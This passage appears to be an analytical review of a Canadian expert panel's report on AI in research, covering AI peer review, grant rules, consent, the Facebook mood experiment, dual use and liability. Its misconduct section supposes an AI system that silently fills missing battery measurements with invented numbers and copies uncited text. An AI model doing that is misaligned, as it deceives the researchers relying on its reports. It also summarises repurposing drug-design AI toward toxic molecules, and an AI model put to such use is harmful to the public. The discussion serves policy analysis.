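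The gap in output does not show that AI tripled anyone's productivity, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. Whatever the cause of the gap, a funder that rewards publications and citations will favour AI users, which can contribute to the Matthew effect. The narrowing of topics is much smaller than the gap in output, and the study did not test whether funding decisions caused it.

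AlphaFold is a counterexample to the idea that AI draws researchers towards subjects that are already well studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They found no similar shift in early-stage drug development so far. AlphaFold's developers filled gaps in the data by releasing its predictions free of charge, including those for proteins that few people had studied. A tool that works only where data is already plentiful would be more likely to draw researchers towards crowded subjects.

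AI has improved at peer review faster than the panel's cautious discussion suggested. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid experts, and the AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. King and Worthington also cite earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

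The editors' verdict matters because an AI judge may favour AI writing. More capable models may not solve this problem. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own output and sometimes made it worse. A model that reviews well may also not be good at other research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

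A useful review of a finished paper doesn't guarantee a good funding decision. A grant committee has to compare proposals for work not yet done, and some of the best may look strange. King and Worthington list earlier studies in which AI reviewers failed to reward novelty or favoured famous authors and institutions, both patterns the panel feared. Their own result supports giving authors AI feedback more strongly than it supports letting AI rank grant applications.

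### Canada's rules on AI in grant applications

The Tri-Agencies and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research equipment and facilities, now have rules on AI use for applicants and reviewers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the development and review* of funding applications, applicants may use generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or other content). The named applicant remains accountable for everything in the application, including the accuracy of its sources.

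Applicants do not have to disclose that they used AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory reported that an earlier version, released in November 2024, required applicants to state whether they had used it.

The rule is much stricter for reviewers, who may not use public, online or university-provided generative AI tools to review applications. They cannot upload an application, even to translate it, or paste in a draft of their own review. The agencies prohibit this because an upload could expose personal information or an applicant's unpublished ideas. CIFAR, one of the report's sponsors, also bars its reviewers from using public online tools.

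The ban also happens to guard against a reviewer's AI model favouring proposals that it helped to write, which nobody could identify without disclosure. But the guidance covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a conventional program that an agency used to predict the impact of research.

Past decisions can also influence applications before any reviewer sees them. Western University in Ontario is piloting a tool that predicts reviewers' criticisms of a draft proposal, using critiques from past competitions as its benchmark. This could help newcomers who have no experienced colleague to ask, but it could also lead applicants to remove whatever earlier committees disliked, including unusual ideas. Researchers at universities without such a tool would not get this help.

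## Consent, misuse and who answers for harm

Canada's funding agencies hold a named applicant responsible for whatever AI contributes to a grant proposal. Responsibility is harder to assign once the research begins. A study can affect people who never agreed to take part, someone else can put its results to harmful use, and an AI system can invent data without the researcher noticing.

### Why individual consent fits AI research poorly

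Canadian universities that receive Tri-Agency money must follow TCPS 2, the federal policy on research involving humans. A research ethics board reviews each study before it begins, and researchers normally explain the risks to people before they take part. This works well for a drug trial, where the researchers know who is taking the drug and roughly what could go wrong. The Council of Canadian Academies panel argued that it works less well for AI research, which often uses large datasets about people who don't know they are in a study.

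Much of that data is public. TCPS 2 exempts studies from review if they rely only on information in the public domain, the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the researchers do not interact with them online. The exemption suits a historian reading old newspapers, but it assumes that the risk depends on what the data is and how researchers got it. AI can create new risks by combining harmless pieces of data. Suppose a runner posts times on a fitness site, complains of tiredness on a forum and names an employer on a professional network. A model that links the three could infer a heart condition the runner has never disclosed.

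The panel's starkest example, from outside science, was Clearview AI, an American company that copied images of faces from public websites and sold police forces and businesses a tool for searching them. Canadian privacy commissioners found that collecting the images broke federal and provincial law, even though they were publicly available. The company rejected the findings, and the commissioners had little power to enforce them across the border.

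Consent is also limited by what people can foresee. Someone who agrees to a sleep study in 2020 cannot know what a model might infer from the same recordings in 2030. Under TCPS 2, researchers can reuse information without asking again if they meet certain conditions, and the 2022 edition added rules for "broad consent", in which participants agree to unspecified future research. Asking for broad consent makes the uncertainty clear to participants, but they still cannot be well informed about uses that nobody has thought of.

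The panel pointed to dynamic consent as an alternative, in which researchers stay in touch with participants, who can say which new uses of their data they will allow. This could work for a few thousand volunteers in a health study, but not for millions of social media posts whose authors the researchers cannot contact.

Even perfect individual consent would not prevent harm to groups. Suppose 500 residents of a town willingly give their health data to a project, which finds that people in the town have a high risk of kidney disease. Insurers then raise premiums for all 20,000 residents. The project has kept its promises to the 500 participants, but the increase also affects 19,500 people who were never asked for consent. Removing names from the data would not help, because the harm comes from an accurate finding about the town.

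Asking the group for permission works only if someone can speak for it. A First Nation has a government that can negotiate with researchers, and TCPS 2 already calls for community engagement in research that affects Indigenous communities. People who post about insomnia have no such body. For groups like these, it is more practical to have someone other than the researchers consider the possible harm before the work starts.

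### The Facebook experiment

The panel's main case was a 2014 study by researchers at Facebook and Cornell University. They tested whether emotions spread between people online by changing what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook's software selects for each user. Some saw fewer positive posts than usual and others saw fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words themselves, but the effect was very small, about a tenth of a percentage point.

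None of the Facebook users in the experiment knew about it or had directly agreed to take part. Facebook relied on its Data Use Policy, which users accept when they join. Critics objected that accepting a website's terms is not informed consent to an experiment on one's mood.

More than 30 ethicists signed Michelle Meyer's defence of the research. They argued that Facebook changed its feed all the time, so the study added little or no risk and was consistent with what users could reasonably expect. Asking for consent might also have spoiled the result, since people may write differently if they know researchers are studying their mood. The signatories warned that unfair criticism "could have a chilling effect on valuable research" and lead companies to run similar experiments in secret. One of them, Eric Meslin, was the Council's president when "Leaps and Boundaries" appeared. The report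 disclosed this in a footnote.

The defence is persuasive that the risk was small, given how small the effect was. It is weaker on what users could expect, because it uses the company's own practices as the standard. By that measure, the more a company manipulates its feed, the more manipulation its users can "reasonably" expect. According to the panel, both sides agreed that an ethics board should have approved the study. TCPS 2 allows research without prior consent in some circumstances, but a board has to decide whether they apply. The panel noted that research with big data or AI does not always get this review.

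### Stanford's review of harm to society

An ethics board might have improved the Facebook study, but it would probably have done little for the town with kidney disease. Boards exist to protect the people taking part in a study. Under American federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. The panel called traditional boards "ill-equipped" to consider effects on social groups.

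Researchers seldom raise such effects unprompted. The panel cited an analysis of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, of which only 2% discussed potential harms. That analysis is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, although the report's reference list mistakenly gives another paper by Birhane. The study's final version, published in 2022, puts the share at 1%. It also recorded which qualities were presented as valuable in the papers, which came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Performance, novelty and efficiency were among the most common, while ethical principles and users' rights rarely appeared.

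The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 to describe the broader impact of their work. The figure therefore reflects only what authors wrote without being asked. Some may have thought about harm and left it out, and many of the papers were abstract enough that the harms would have been hard to predict.

Stanford University tried asking much earlier, before the research begins. Its Ethics and Society Review works like this:

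1. Researchers apply to a university programme for AI funding, and the programme judges the scientific merit of their proposals.
2. The applicants write a statement about the risks to society, to groups within it (especially marginalised ones) and to the world as a whole.
3. They set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the design of the project follows them.
4. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement, looks for risks the applicants have missed, and suggests changes.
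5. The applicants and the panel discuss the project until the panel is satisfied, and only then does the programme release the money.

*ESR: Ethics and Society Review of artificial intelligence research* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the review's first year, in which a panel considered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

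These results are encouraging, since the process could easily have become a form to fill in. But they are based on researchers' own accounts, there was no comparison group, and changing a study's design does not necessarily prevent harm. The review's power also comes from its control over funding, so a company that pays for its own research, as Facebook did, could ignore it.

### What the report says about misuse

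In its first year, the Stanford panel raised the issue of dual use, meaning that the same research can serve beneficial and harmful ends. "Leaps and Boundaries" says little about it. The report does not use the term in its discussion of misuse and has no section on how someone might deliberately use scientific AI to cause harm. Security was largely outside its scope, but this is still a serious omission in a report on the risks of AI in research.

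The report comes closest to addressing misuse in a passage on the tension between openness and prudence. Releasing code and data lets others check and build on them, but restricting access may be prudent when someone could misuse them. The panel, following Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, said that the choice should depend on how serious the potential misuse is, how much would be lost through secrecy, and whether restricting access would work. This is sound advice, but the panel did not apply it to a case. The advice matters for the remedies the panel proposed elsewhere, because shared code that lets a second laboratory repeat an experiment can also help someone who intends harm.

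The report covers attacks against AI systems in more detail. An attacker might corrupt the training data so that a model makes mistakes, or steal the model itself. The panel recommended testing systems at the design stage against mock attackers who know everything about them. It found little research on cybersecurity for AI in science, and noted that Canada's AI policies had focused less on security than other countries' had. It also noted that people can repurpose scientific AI for other applications, but as part of explaining why governments worried about theft and espionage.

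Preventing theft does not stop misuse by people who already have access. Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in March 2022, two months before the report. They worked for a small company whose software designed potential medicines and normally steered away from toxic molecules. For a conference on chemical weapons, they used their existing access to have the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical warfare agents. They made none of them, and a design is still far from a weapon because someone would have to produce the substance. They wrote that they had never seriously considered this kind of misuse before the conference invited them.

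The evidence on biology since then is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. Seven months later, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

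These findings are compatible, because the trial measured what beginners did with older models, while Anthropic made a precautionary judgement about a newer one. The trial is better evidence about actual laboratory work, but models have improved too much since mid-2025 for it to reassure us about current ones. It is also weak evidence about trained scientists with specialised software, the people Urbina's experiment gives us reason to worry about.

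### When an AI system fabricates data

Research misconduct is a more ordinary problem than weapons. The RCR Framework, which sets the Tri-Agencies' rules on responsible research, prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, among other things. The Council of Canadian Academies panel asked, but did not answer, "who, or what, exactly is responsible" when such conduct can be traced to a task an AI system completed.

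In a hypothetical case, a chemist with a federal grant asks a commercial AI system to analyse 200 measurements of a new battery material and draft a paper. Twelve of the measurements are missing because a sensor failed during the experiment. The system fills the gaps with plausible numbers without disclosing it, and copies a paragraph from another group's article without citing it. The chemist reads the draft and publishes it. A year later, a researcher at a rival laboratory notices that 12 of the values look too neat.

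The chemist has probably committed a breach. The paper contains made-up data and someone else's words, and the framework's definitions of fabrication and plagiarism do not depend on which tool produced them. Under the 2021 edition, an honest mistake can still be a breach, and intent affects only how severe the consequences should be. Finding a breach here seems fair, because comparing the paper with the raw data would have revealed the 12 extra numbers. It would seem less fair if the system had made a subtle error among millions of data points that no person could have checked.

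The university has to look into the allegation and, if it seems well founded, investigate. It will need the prompts, the draft and a record of what the system did, but the chemist may not have kept any of them. The university may also have bought the system for its staff and encouraged them to use it, in which case it is investigating a failure it contributed to.

The funding agency can ask for a correction, stop payments or bar the chemist from future grants. It has no such power over the company that made the system.

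The developer never agreed to follow the framework, and it may tell customers in its terms of use to check everything. Yet it knows the most about how often the system invents numbers, and only the developer can make the system leave gaps unfilled for every customer.

There is usually someone to blame for harm. But the rules hold the researcher responsible, even though a developer the rules do not cover has much of the control. The panel suggested designing AI systems to follow research ethics, which would help if, for example, the systems flagged missing data and kept a log. People would still have to answer for the result, since a university cannot discipline software.

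Conversely, the panel saw a risk that if AI became the standard way to ensure accuracy, funders might see work done without it as careless.

### Why legal liability is hard to assign

If the battery later caught fire and injured someone, a court would have to decide who caused the injury. Many people may have built the AI system, supplied its data and used it, and if the system is a black box, nobody may be able to show which step led to the fault. Product liability usually requires a defect, and an AI system can cause harm without having one. It may also be unclear whether the system is a product or a service, which fall under different rules. The panel described several possible solutions, including making producers or operators automatically liable and giving AI systems legal personhood. It noted that the European Parliament had rejected personhood and favoured strict liability for high-risk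 systems, under which an operator pays for harm even without being at fault. The panel expected contracts to fill some of the gaps until the law changed, but a contract between a university and a developer does not help an injured person who is not a party to it.

The European Union has since taken a narrower approach. It dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases. The rules would help the person with burns but not a laboratory that wasted a year trying to build on the chemist's paper, because they cover injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial losses.

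### What the panel wanted, and what Canada did

The panel asked universities, funders and companies to consider harm to society as well as to individuals when they updated their ethical frameworks. It also wanted them to teach future scientists to recognise ethical problems, citing the University of Toronto, which was adding ethics modules to computer science courses. It reported advice from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, that researchers describe the likely consequences of their work and that journals and conferences review those descriptions.

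The panel saw a gap in Canadian law. The federal directive on automated decisions covered only the federal government and its suppliers. Privacy laws covered only personal data, so they did not apply to much of science and engineering. The panel hoped that reform of private-sector privacy law could become the "nucleus" of something broader.

For a while this seemed likely. A month after the report appeared, the government introduced Bill C-27, which combined privacy reform with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems in interprovincial and international trade, so it would have reached commercial developers more easily than university laboratories. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as an earlier privacy bill had died with the 2021 election.

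Canada has gone further on research security. In 2021 it introduced security guidelines for research partnerships, and since May 2024 its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has barred some projects from federal grants. A project is ineligible if it aims to advance a listed technology, which can include AI, and any of its researchers has ties to a listed foreign organisation connected to military or state security bodies. The policy does not target, for example, an astronomer who only uses existing AI tools. It is meant to keep knowledge from reaching foreign states, and would not have stopped Urbina's experiment, which involved no foreign partner.

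Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer, told the House of Commons science committee in February 2026 that federal security guidelines had had no effect in practice. He said a quick search had found more than 26 patents since 2023 involving the Chinese company Huawei and at least ten Canadian universities. The patents show collaboration, but they can appear years after the research, and rules on federal grants do not cover all research that a company funds itself.

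Broader federal policy was still unsettled in 2026. At the same meeting, Taylor Owen, who had advised the government's AI strategy task force, said that only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI systems and 88% wanted stronger governance. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Science and Research*, Owen argues that Canada does not need a sweeping AI law and could instead revive and amend its failed bills on privacy and online harms. Those changes would better protect people from chatbots and misuse of their personal data, but would do little about fabricated research data, such as invented measurements of a battery material.

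In its *Submission to the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2026), Universities Canada asks for more computing power, more money for researchers, and for universities to remain "core partners" in shaping AI regulation. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology resumed a study of AI's opportunities, risks and regulation on 1 June, according to its *Evidence* (2026).

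The Council's president, Tijs Creutzberg, also appeared before the science committee in February. Creutzberg had been the Council's director of assessments when the panel wrote its report, and repeated its question about "who or what exactly is responsible for research conduct" almost word for word. Creutzberg described "general legal ambiguity" when AI tools contribute to a discovery, an error or a safety risk, and went beyond the 2022 report in one respect, telling the committee that researchers and administrators needed to understand AI's "dual-use risks" and their shared responsibility for security.
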